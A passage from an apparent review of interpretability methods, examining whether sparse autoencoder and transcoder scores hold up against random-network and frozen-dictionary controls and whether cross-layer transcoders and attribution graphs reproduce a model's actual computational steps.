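Such scores need a baseline, because some similarity arises by chance. In a space of 512 dimensions, the closest of 16,000 random directions to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of nearly 0.2. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares every result with a baseline from random dictionaries. When training was short, reconstruction could appear to level off while the similarity between two runs' decoders was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training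 brought the directions closer together, but agreement about when the latents were active lagged behind. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off could therefore have a dictionary that depended almost entirely on the random seed.

Two latents with similar directions may not be interchangeable. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output when ablated. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed this test was higher in a later layer than in an earlier one.

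The differences between runs may be less arbitrary than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear with a new seed. The unstable latents often seemed to divide the same small region of the activation space in different ways. For instance, if a model represented the days of the week on a circle, two SAEs might both find the plane of the circle but place their latents at different points around it. The real finding would then be the plane, since neither set of latents would be the right one.

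Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Individual unstable latents had little effect, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. This is more reassuring for people studying the model's typical behaviour than for auditors looking for rare behaviour, which hardly affects average reconstruction and prediction performance.

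## Do the scores fall when there is nothing learned to find?

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still reflect something other than what a network has learned. A known-groups test can reveal this, because a score that measures learned structure should drop when a researcher removes the learning and changes nothing else.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. In the paper's example, a simple classifier can tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance using the activations of BERT, an older language model, even when BERT's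 weights are random. A random network still passes on some information about which words are in a sentence, so the fair comparison for a trained network is a random network rather than chance.

A researcher can remove what was learned by randomizing either the network or part of its SAE. Randomizing the network tests whether a score depends on what the network learned. Randomizing part of the SAE tests whether the score depends on the SAE having found the right latents in a trained network.

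### Networks with random weights

Bricken and colleagues tried the first kind of test in 2023. They shuffled the weights within each matrix of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these.

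Human ratings of the latents favoured the trained network. So did a test in which a language model used a latent's description to predict which tokens the latent would make more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one. But the shuffled network had the higher median automatic interpretation score.

Single-token latents explain this, because they are very easy to describe and the shuffled network had more of them. Suppose single-token latents score 0.8 in both networks, while other latents score 0.5 in the trained network and 0.3 in the shuffled one. If single-token latents make up 20% of the trained network's latents and 70% of the shuffled network's, the average is 0.56 for the trained network and 0.65 for the shuffled one, even though neither kind of latent scores higher in the shuffled network. When Bricken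 and colleagues excluded the single-token latents, the trained network did score higher, and the shuffled network's remaining latents scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

The test of effects separates the trained network from the shuffled one because shuffling scrambles the weights after the SAE's layer. The tokens a latent promotes are then unrelated to the text that activates it. SAE training never uses those later weights, so if a latent in the trained network is active on Arabic script and also promotes Arabic tokens, that match must come from the network.

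*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues first released in January 2025 and revised in 2026, extended the test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- one with random numbers in place of all the trained weights;
- one with random numbers everywhere except in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input, and the matching weights at its output;
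- one with the weights that the model had before training began.

As a further control, they fed the trained model noise in place of the token embeddings, so its activations contained no information about the text.

In many settings, SAEs for the random networks explained about as much variance as SAEs for the trained ones and had similar automatic interpretation scores. The fuzzing scores were particularly close in the larger models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found features the network learned to compute. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

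Some interpretability researchers thought the first version of the paper was better evidence about the scoring than about SAEs. In a forum thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one noted that all three sample latents the paper showed for random networks were single-token ones. Another would "strongly bet" that the latents of a random network are of much lower quality. Both comments are compatible with the paper's conclusion, because if the latents are much worse but score the same, the score does not reflect the difference.

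### Why loss recovered doesn't help here

Spliced-in loss, when reported as loss recovered, does not reliably distinguish a trained network from a random one. Loss recovered divides by the gap between the zero-ablated loss and the intact loss. A random network has almost no gap, because it predicts the next token about as badly with its activations as without them.

Suppose a network with random weights has an intact loss of 10.82 nats and a zero-ablated loss of 10.83. If the spliced-in loss is 10.81, loss recovered is 0.02/0.01, or 200%. If the spliced-in loss is 10.85, loss recovered is −200%. These tiny differences in loss arise by chance from the random weights, so the score doesn't measure the SAE's quality. Researchers can still compare variance explained, because a random network's activations vary.

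### Counting the tokens behind a latent

Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that did separate the groups. They looked at how a latent's activity was spread over different tokens and computed the entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. A latent that is active only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread equally over 16 tokens has an entropy of ln 16, or about 2.8 nats. Latents from trained networks tended to have higher entropy, especially in later layers, where we would expect a network to represent more abstract things than the token it has just read.

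Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. Entropy alone doesn't show whether a latent is meaningful. A latent that was active on tokens at random would have higher entropy than any meaningful latent, and a network may well use a variable for a single common word, which would have low entropy. The measure is most useful alongside an interpretation score, because a latent that is active on many different tokens and still has an accurate description is much stronger evidence of learning than one that responds only to "file".

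### What a random network keeps

There is another reply to these results, which is that a random network may contain real sparse structure. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The random layer changes the feature directions from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same and just as sparse. An SAE could therefore recover z about as well after the layer as before it, at least while WD keeps the features reasonably distinct. Text has sparse structure that a random layer can pass on, since each position holds only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens.

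Real layers also include nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues ran artificial data through a small random network with a nonlinearity. Some of the data were sparse sums of known features, and the rest were Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. At the same variance explained, SAEs could represent the sparse inputs far more sparsely than the noise inputs. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, because they looked fairly sparse for both kinds of input. Real word vectors also looked sparser after passing through the network.

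A random network may pass on sparse structure from the text, create the appearance of it, or both. Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in language models. If the structure comes from the text, the SAE's latents are real variables in the random network's activations and their good scores are deserved, but those scores don't show that training put the variables there. If the network makes noise look sparse, the problem is worse, because a good reconstruction with few active latents wouldn't show that there were any sparse features.

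Neither explanation makes the scores more useful to an auditor, who can see which token is present by reading the text. An auditor needs to know what the model learned to do with the text, and the average scores barely changed when that learning was removed.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and removed learning from the SAE. In February 2026 they proposed three controls:

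- In a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains normally.
- In a frozen encoder, the patterns that the latents respond to stay random. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with an L0 of 160. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one or five latents, and causal editing is the RAVEL score.

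| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that their controls match fully trained SAEs on probing and causal editing. The best control for probing, the frozen decoder, scored 0.69 against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the best for causal editing, the soft-frozen decoder, scored 0.73 against 0.72. No single control does well on every score. The fully frozen versions explain much less variance. With JumpReLU SAEs, the frozen decoder reached 0.58 and the frozen encoder 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE.

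The gaps also look larger relative to a baseline. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5, so the trained SAE's single latents improve on guessing by 0.22 and the frozen encoder's by 0.14, a little under two-thirds as much. On RAVEL, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts unchanged. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly above that baseline, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is well above it.

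The same baseline matters for the other places where they ran the test. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE had an editing score of 0.51, and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The scores match mainly because the trained SAE, like the controls, could hardly edit anything there.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main measurements with three random seeds, on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than a control in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 of 30 comparisons, and at editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds, a comparison that isn't significant is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

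### Which part does the score test?

The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on automatic interpretation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The small gap is less surprising given that neither automatic interpretation nor sparse probing uses the decoder, and a soft-frozen SAE's encoder trains freely. This also explains why the frozen decoder did so well on probing.

The frozen encoder is the relevant control for both scores, and the interpretation score does fall for it. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Some of the controls' best latents were still easy to understand, including ones that responded to deadlines and future events or to words for kindness. A random direction can respond to something recognizable in a trained network's activations, and with tens of thousands of latents a few will do so by chance.

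### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The claim that SAEs do no better than random depends mostly on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how much that control can learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any given feature has a chance below 1 in 10³¹⁵ of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with even one starting direction. They infer that the control can't align its directions with the model's features, and that its good scores must come from combining nearly random directions.

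The calculation rules out an exact match, but it leaves a lot of room for a partial one. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent may move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, which is within the limit, and its cosine with f is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A latent with a cosine of 0.6 to a feature has therefore learned a lot about that feature's direction.

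Several such latents together can match a feature more closely than any one of them does. If ten latents all tilt towards the same feature from unrelated starting points, their random parts mostly cancel when their directions are added, and the sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with the feature. RAVEL's edits can change many latents at once, so an edit made through a soft-frozen SAE could change a fact accurately even though none of the SAE's latents points closely at any feature.

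Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which makes it possible to check this argument. The second column gives the largest cosine that a latent can have with a feature at right angles to its starting direction. (The frozen decoder in the top row started from directions spread evenly in all directions, like the soft-frozen ones. The frozen decoder in the earlier table started from random directions that followed the overall spread of the activations, which is itself information about the network, and it explained more variance.)

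| Minimum cosine with the start | Possible cosine with a feature | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores fall little as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. The largest drops come between 0.95 and a fully frozen decoder, where the editing score falls from 0.68 to 0.56 and variance explained from 0.69 to 0.43. A small learned change in direction therefore accounts for most of the improvement over random directions. The probing score doesn't follow this pattern, as we would expect, because it doesn't depend on the decoder.

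The soft-frozen results therefore show that an SAE can score well when no single latent matches a feature, not that it can score well without learning anything. Even starting from the closest of 73,728 random directions, a soft-frozen latent could reach a cosine of only about 0.67 with a given feature, below the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues required for recovery in their artificial data. By that standard, the SAE would almost certainly recover none of the model's features, yet its editing score equals that of a fully trained SAE.

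Korznikov and colleagues argue that single latents need to match features because people label, amplify and ablate latents one at a time. For audits, this is a good answer to the defence that groups of latents carry the meaning in SAEs, because a latent that is 0.6 times a feature's direction plus 0.8 times a random one isn't a variable the network uses.

They also chose this control because of how early the score rises in ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE had reached a variance explained of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. They suggest that the encoder mainly learns to choose well among directions that are good enough, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

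They advise developers of new SAE designs to train all three controls on the same data and to examine the gaps on each score separately rather than look for a single pass or fail. This would improve on current practice with little extra effort. Reporting which part of the SAE each score depends on would be better still, so that nobody mistakes an irrelevant control for a demanding one.

### Scores that do fall

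The same problem arises with SAEs for image models. Korznikov and colleagues compared the images that activated trained and random SAEs for CLIP, a model that links images and text. Some trained latents were clearly more coherent than random ones, but many were ambiguous. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compares several scores on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. It uses photographs of birds that people had labelled with attributes such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

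Three existing scores gave mixed results:

- One measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. It hardly changed between the three conditions.
- One trains a predictor to connect latents with labelled attributes. It separated the conditions on the everyday scenes but not on the birds.
- One measures whether images that are close together in the original model stay close together in the SAE's latents. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones.

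The last result makes sense if we think of an untrained encoder as a random projection, since random projections tend to preserve distances. The score was measuring a real property, but one that training an SAE isn't meant to improve.

Klotz and colleagues propose two other scores, and both fell clearly for the untrained SAE and for random activations. For one of these, the matching score, they look for up to three latents that are active on the same images as each labelled attribute. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and the chosen latents are active on 120 images, including 80 of those 100. Precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. The attribute's score is their harmonic mean, 0.73, and the SAE's score is the average over all attributes.

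Larger dictionaries are more likely to match a label by chance, so when Klotz and colleagues compare dictionaries, they subtract from each one's score the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Researchers could do the same with many of the scores for language models.

Their other score tests whether the matched latents respond when only one thing in the image changes. They used an image generator to edit photographs, for instance turning a bird's plain breast spotted while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same, and they checked the edits. Then they computed

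score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Each Δ is the change in the share of images in which at least one of the attribute's matched latents is active. If the share for "spotted" rises from 10% to 70% and the share for "plain" falls from 80% to 30%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5), or 1.1. The score was close to zero for the untrained SAE and for random activations.

The edits catch errors that the labels alone would miss. If spotted birds usually sit in reeds, a latent for reeds will match the label "spotted", but it won't respond when someone adds spots to a bird on a lawn. In TopK SAEs for the bird images, the matching score mostly rose with dictionary size, while the score from edits peaked early and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated or negatively correlated across SAEs, depending on how Klotz and colleagues chose the matching latents.

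Both scores use information from outside the SAE. They require a latent to match an attribute that people had already named, whereas an automatic interpretation score accepts any description that fits the latent, including "the token 'file'". But using labels isn't enough, since the predictor-based score also uses them and failed on the birds. Part of that score can come from the predictor itself, which can find combinations of random latents that happen to carry the attribute.

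These scores still have important limitations. Klotz and colleagues tested scores they had designed themselves, and their control was a completely untrained SAE, which is an easier test than a soft-frozen SAE, whose encoder learns freely. The scores can't detect a correct latent for something nobody labelled, which is a serious limit for an auditor looking for unanticipated behaviour. They also test only what a latent responds to. Editing the image changes the model's input, so a latent could respond correctly to every edit even if it had no effect on the rest of the model.

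## Can a replacement model give the right outputs by the wrong steps?

An SAE describes what a network holds at one layer, but an auditor also wants to know how the network gets from one layer to the next. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which does further computation on each token separately. A transcoder, which is built like an SAE, learns to predict the MLP's output from its input x. Its training loss is

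‖MLP(x) − (Dz + c)‖² + sparsity penalty

A transcoder's latent therefore stands for a step in a computation. When a certain pattern appears in the input, the latent adds a certain direction to the output.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for a layer is the sum of what all latents up to that layer write to it. This is useful because models often repeat the same variable in layer after layer, and a CLT can represent it once, while separate transcoders need a latent for it at each layer.

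### From transcoders to a graph of causes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They substituted the CLTs for the models' MLPs to make replacement models, which keep the original attention but compute everything else with latents. The best replacement for the research model had 10 million latents, and its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy predictions.

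The replacement model's outputs aren't close enough to the original's to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the CLT's reconstruction errors as fixed values and freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The local model's output on that prompt then exactly matches the original's. The construction guarantees this match, so they point out that it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

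With attention frozen, the input to each latent is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. The researchers draw these as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which stand for the parts that the CLT failed to reconstruct. An arrow from one latent to another has the weight

(activity of the first latent) × (strength of its connection to the second)

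For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to latents that promote the names of sports in general. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to latents related to basketball, and together the two paths promote the output "basketball".

This account describes the replacement model's steps, which explain the original model only if the original works in the same way.

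### A transcoder that memorised something its model didn't

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case where the steps differ. The layer to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two units for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each number's result depends only on that number, not on the others in the list. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these units.

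Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned a latent for the whole list, which contributes

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p itself, p·x is 3, so the latent's value is 1 and it outputs p, which is correct. On (1, 0, 0, …), p·x is only 1, so the latent is off. The latents for the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer responded to p.

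The sparsity penalty favours the special latent because it handles p alone, while handling p one number at a time takes three active latents. Both methods give the right output. Olah found that the special latent appeared only with both repeated data and pressure for sparsity. Such a latent would faithfully describe a model that had memorised p, but this layer treats p like any other list.

The mistake shows up if we change p slightly. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1, …). The special latent's value also falls to 0.9, so the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, …), assuming no other latent becomes active. The transcoder's output on p is exactly right, but its outputs don't depend on the same inputs as the layer's.

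A layer's Jacobian is a table of these dependencies, showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the true table for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whereas the special latent's table has ones everywhere. Olah proposes adding a penalty to the training loss for the squared difference between the two tables, summed over all entries, which is 6 in this example. Computing the full tables for a real model would take a great deal of computation, but testing random directions gives an estimate with far less. In the toy model, the penalty eliminated the special latent but left some of the others slightly distorted.

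Matching the Jacobian has two known problems. Part of the match can be artificial, because a transcoder can learn latents that are barely active but have very large weights, which change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. And if a real layer uses superposition, its Jacobian will include interference between features, which a good explanation should leave out. Olah therefore doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly, and describes the whole note as preliminary and low-confidence.

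Olah also gives a reason to expect only limited divergence. A transcoder has to reproduce the model's state after every layer, and two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This argument applies less strongly to a CLT, because it can produce a late layer's output from latents at a much earlier layer.

### Turning two steps into one

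*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows how a CLT can skip a step. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four units:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
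- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. So the network compares the members of each pair, then combines the results.

They trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected cases where a pair matched, and cancelled the corresponding results. In the CLT, the final answer doesn't depend on the intermediate results, but in the real network it does, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation.

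Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer's output, also reconstructed everything perfectly. Their second-layer latents read e, f, g and h, as the real network does. Reconstruction accuracy therefore didn't show which account was right.

The training objective favours the shortcut because a latent that is already active can write to another layer with little added penalty. Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's output directions. If one latent writes a direction of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined length is √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate latents would have a total of 2. The same arithmetic favours absorption in an SAE. The penalty also levels off for large values, so the extra writing adds even less to it.

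### Does this happen in language models?

The researchers looked for signs of the same shortcut in real models. In GPT-2 Small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the separate transcoders' graphs were spread fairly evenly across layers.

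We would expect this if CLTs skip steps, but we would also expect roughly this if they work as intended. A CLT that represents a repeated variable once, at the layer where it first appears, will have more latents in early layers even if it skips nothing. The two sets of transcoders for Gemma also came from different developers, so other differences in training might matter.

For example, many models have memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". The separate transcoders suggest that general grammar contributes to this prediction. Some of their latents promote forms of "sell", and others respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another such verb. The verb-list latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling"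 instead, and doing so had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph suggests that the model simply looks up the memorised text.

Steering along the verb directions can affect the model's output, which favours the account that includes grammar. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers concede that the CLT could be right in this case.

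They suggested penalising each layer's output direction separately, so that writing to two layers would be penalised as much as using two latents. In an online discussion of the work, someone who had tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active latents were spread across layers. This small, informal experiment is some evidence that the shape of the penalty isn't the whole explanation.

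### Is faithfulness just generalization?

Another commenter argued that faithfulness matters only because an unfaithful explanation will make wrong predictions on new inputs. On this view, the Boolean example needed an input on which the CLT and the network disagree, and they would probably disagree on some numbers other than 1 and −1.

A simple lookup table shows that this can work. The unit ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is active on only one of the 16 allowed inputs, and three similar units cover the other cases where the answer is true. Now let a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0. In the real network e is 2 and the other first-layer units are 0, so the output is 1. All four lookup units are at zero. (The trained CLT's weights were different, so it might disagree with the network elsewhere.)

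One of the researchers replied that different mechanisms can produce the same output for every input. For example, two programs could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Testing their outputs on new inputs would never distinguish them. The commenter didn't dispute this but still cared only about errors in prediction.

The right standard depends on the purpose. Any explanation that reliably predicts the model's outputs is enough for someone who only needs to know what it will output on unusual prompts. The steps also need to be right if the goal is to find out whether a model carries out an intermediate calculation, or whether its written reasoning matches what it computes. An explanation with the wrong steps may also fail when developers retrain or edit part of the model, even if it predicted every output correctly before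 the change.

A third objection was that the missing layer may not matter, because a one-layer CLT can in principle reproduce this task perfectly. But a CLT is meant to show how the network does the task, not just imitate it, and reproducing the output doesn't establish that the CLT uses the same steps.

### Scoring the graph

Ameisen and colleagues knew that a replacement model might use different mechanisms from the original model, and they report several checks. Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of latents and tokens instead of error nodes. To compute them, they rescale the arrows into each node so that their absolute sizes sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled sizes along it, and a node's influence is the summed strength of its paths to the output.

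The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains, this is the fraction of the paths that run from the tokens to the output entirely through latents. The completeness score looks at one step at a time:

completeness = Σ (node's influence × share of its input not from errors) / Σ (node's influence)

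Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. The completeness score weights the non-error share of each node's input by that node's influence, which is 1 for the output and 0.8 for the latent, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or 0.67. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for the path that begins in an error node and passes through the latent.

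For one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues give these values:

| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT's advantage on the replacement score may come largely from its shorter paths. If 80% of the input at every step comes from latents or tokens, a two-step path keeps 64% (0.8²) and a four-step path keeps 41% (0.8⁴). On a prompt about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long for the CLT and 3.7 for the separate transcoders. Merging steps therefore raises a CLT's score, whether those steps repeated one variable or were separate stages of a calculation.

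Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement model can give the right outputs by the wrong steps. With a separate transcoder for each layer, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other across layers. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) didn't show this, so if the original model does have this reinforcement, the CLT is unfaithful there.

Neither score measures whether the steps are right. The Boolean CLT made no reconstruction errors, so its graph would have no error nodes and both scores would be 1. The scores depend on how much the latents leave out, so they come closest to measuring the weakest sense of faithfulness. The 50% match in predicted tokens measures the next sense, whether the replacement model gives the same outputs as the original on ordinary inputs.

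Low scores are still a useful warning. When someone asked Haiku to write malware in a garbled mix of capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Auditors will often be interested in unusual prompts like this one. But scores can be high even when the graph omits the important part. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model said "B" because "B" was the marked answer. It didn't show how the model chose that answer, because the model did so through attention, which the method freezes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) mention the same limitation in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making these graphs.

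### Changing the original model

Perturbation experiments are a stronger check. Researchers use the graph to predict the effect of changing some latents' contributions, then make that change in the original model and compare the result with the prediction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the latents belong to the transcoder but the effects are those of the original model. The experiments therefore test faithfulness in the third sense, which requires an explanation to remain correct after changes inside the network.

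For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it were adding 9 and 9 in the last column. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the last column would give 92. Both interventions changed the last digit and left the approximate size intact. This supports the two pathways but not a precise account of what happens within them.

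The researchers also ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of one latent's influence on another had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is good evidence that the graphs contain real causal information, but some of the agreement is almost guaranteed, because when attention is frozen, a latent's direct effect on a later one follows from fixed weights. Only the indirect effects, on latents further along the path, test the explanation.

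Another test compared how activations shifted after the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the shift. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the shifts. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had more interpretable latents, but did slightly worse on this test. A developer who chose a CLT by its reconstruction and interpretability scores could therefore end up with a less faithful one.

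The tests in individual case studies are easier to pass. The researchers usually changed several latents at once, chose the layer that gave the largest effect, and checked only whether other latents and outputs moved in the expected direction. They often had to push latents to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect. They call this validation very coarse and say that an ideal graph would predict how changing any latent affects any other.

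Experimenters can also test a replacement model by replacing only some of the layers. If the replacements have learned to correct one another's errors, the complete set may work well even though individual layers are wrong. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports this test on transcoders that imitate how reasoning training changed a model. Without a training term called the bridging loss, the internal states still looked close to the target's, but the outputs diverged much more when the researchers mixed replaced and original layers.

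### Do real transcoders copy the layer's computation?

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of real transcoders and MLPs, much as Olah had suggested. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two Jacobians are identical up to scale. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3.

Nearly all of this came from latents that copied a single neuron, reading and writing in almost the same directions as the neuron. These latents alone matched the full transcoder's similarity, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. In later layers of the 13 public transcoders tested, neuron copies were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for a large share of the activity, often around half.

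Many of the other latents responded to specific pairs of words. In a test on 1,500 word pairs, the transcoder's chosen latent was most active on the right pair 76% of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never was. So a latent can respond to something very specific, and be easy to describe, without corresponding to a step the layer carries out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the most active neurons, with a small trained correction. Its outputs were closer to the original model's than those of models built from transcoders, but it reconstructed activations much less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who used no such correction, had found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures. With the correction, which replacement is better depends on the measure, and neither measure shows which one has the right steps.

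The Jacobian test covers only very small changes to the input. Latents that copy active neurons will also naturally match part of an MLP's Jacobian, because it is a sum of one term per neuron. A latent that correctly combined several neurons should match too, which makes the 0.05 hard to dismiss, but interference from superposition could lower the figure. Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary signs of the same problem in two CLTs, where latents that wrote more to later layers tended to be less like any neuron.

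### Many circuits for one network

These tests assume there is a right set of steps to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

They first looked for circuits that could do the task alone. Such a network, with two inputs and one output, has 18 connections and so 262,144 possible subsets of connections. Many circuits made no errors, and for each one there were also several consistent ways to assign logical operations to its neurons.

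They then started from candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these have different intermediate steps. Two candidate algorithms each reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% in more than one place in the network. So two different explanations can both pass a test of the third sense perfectly.

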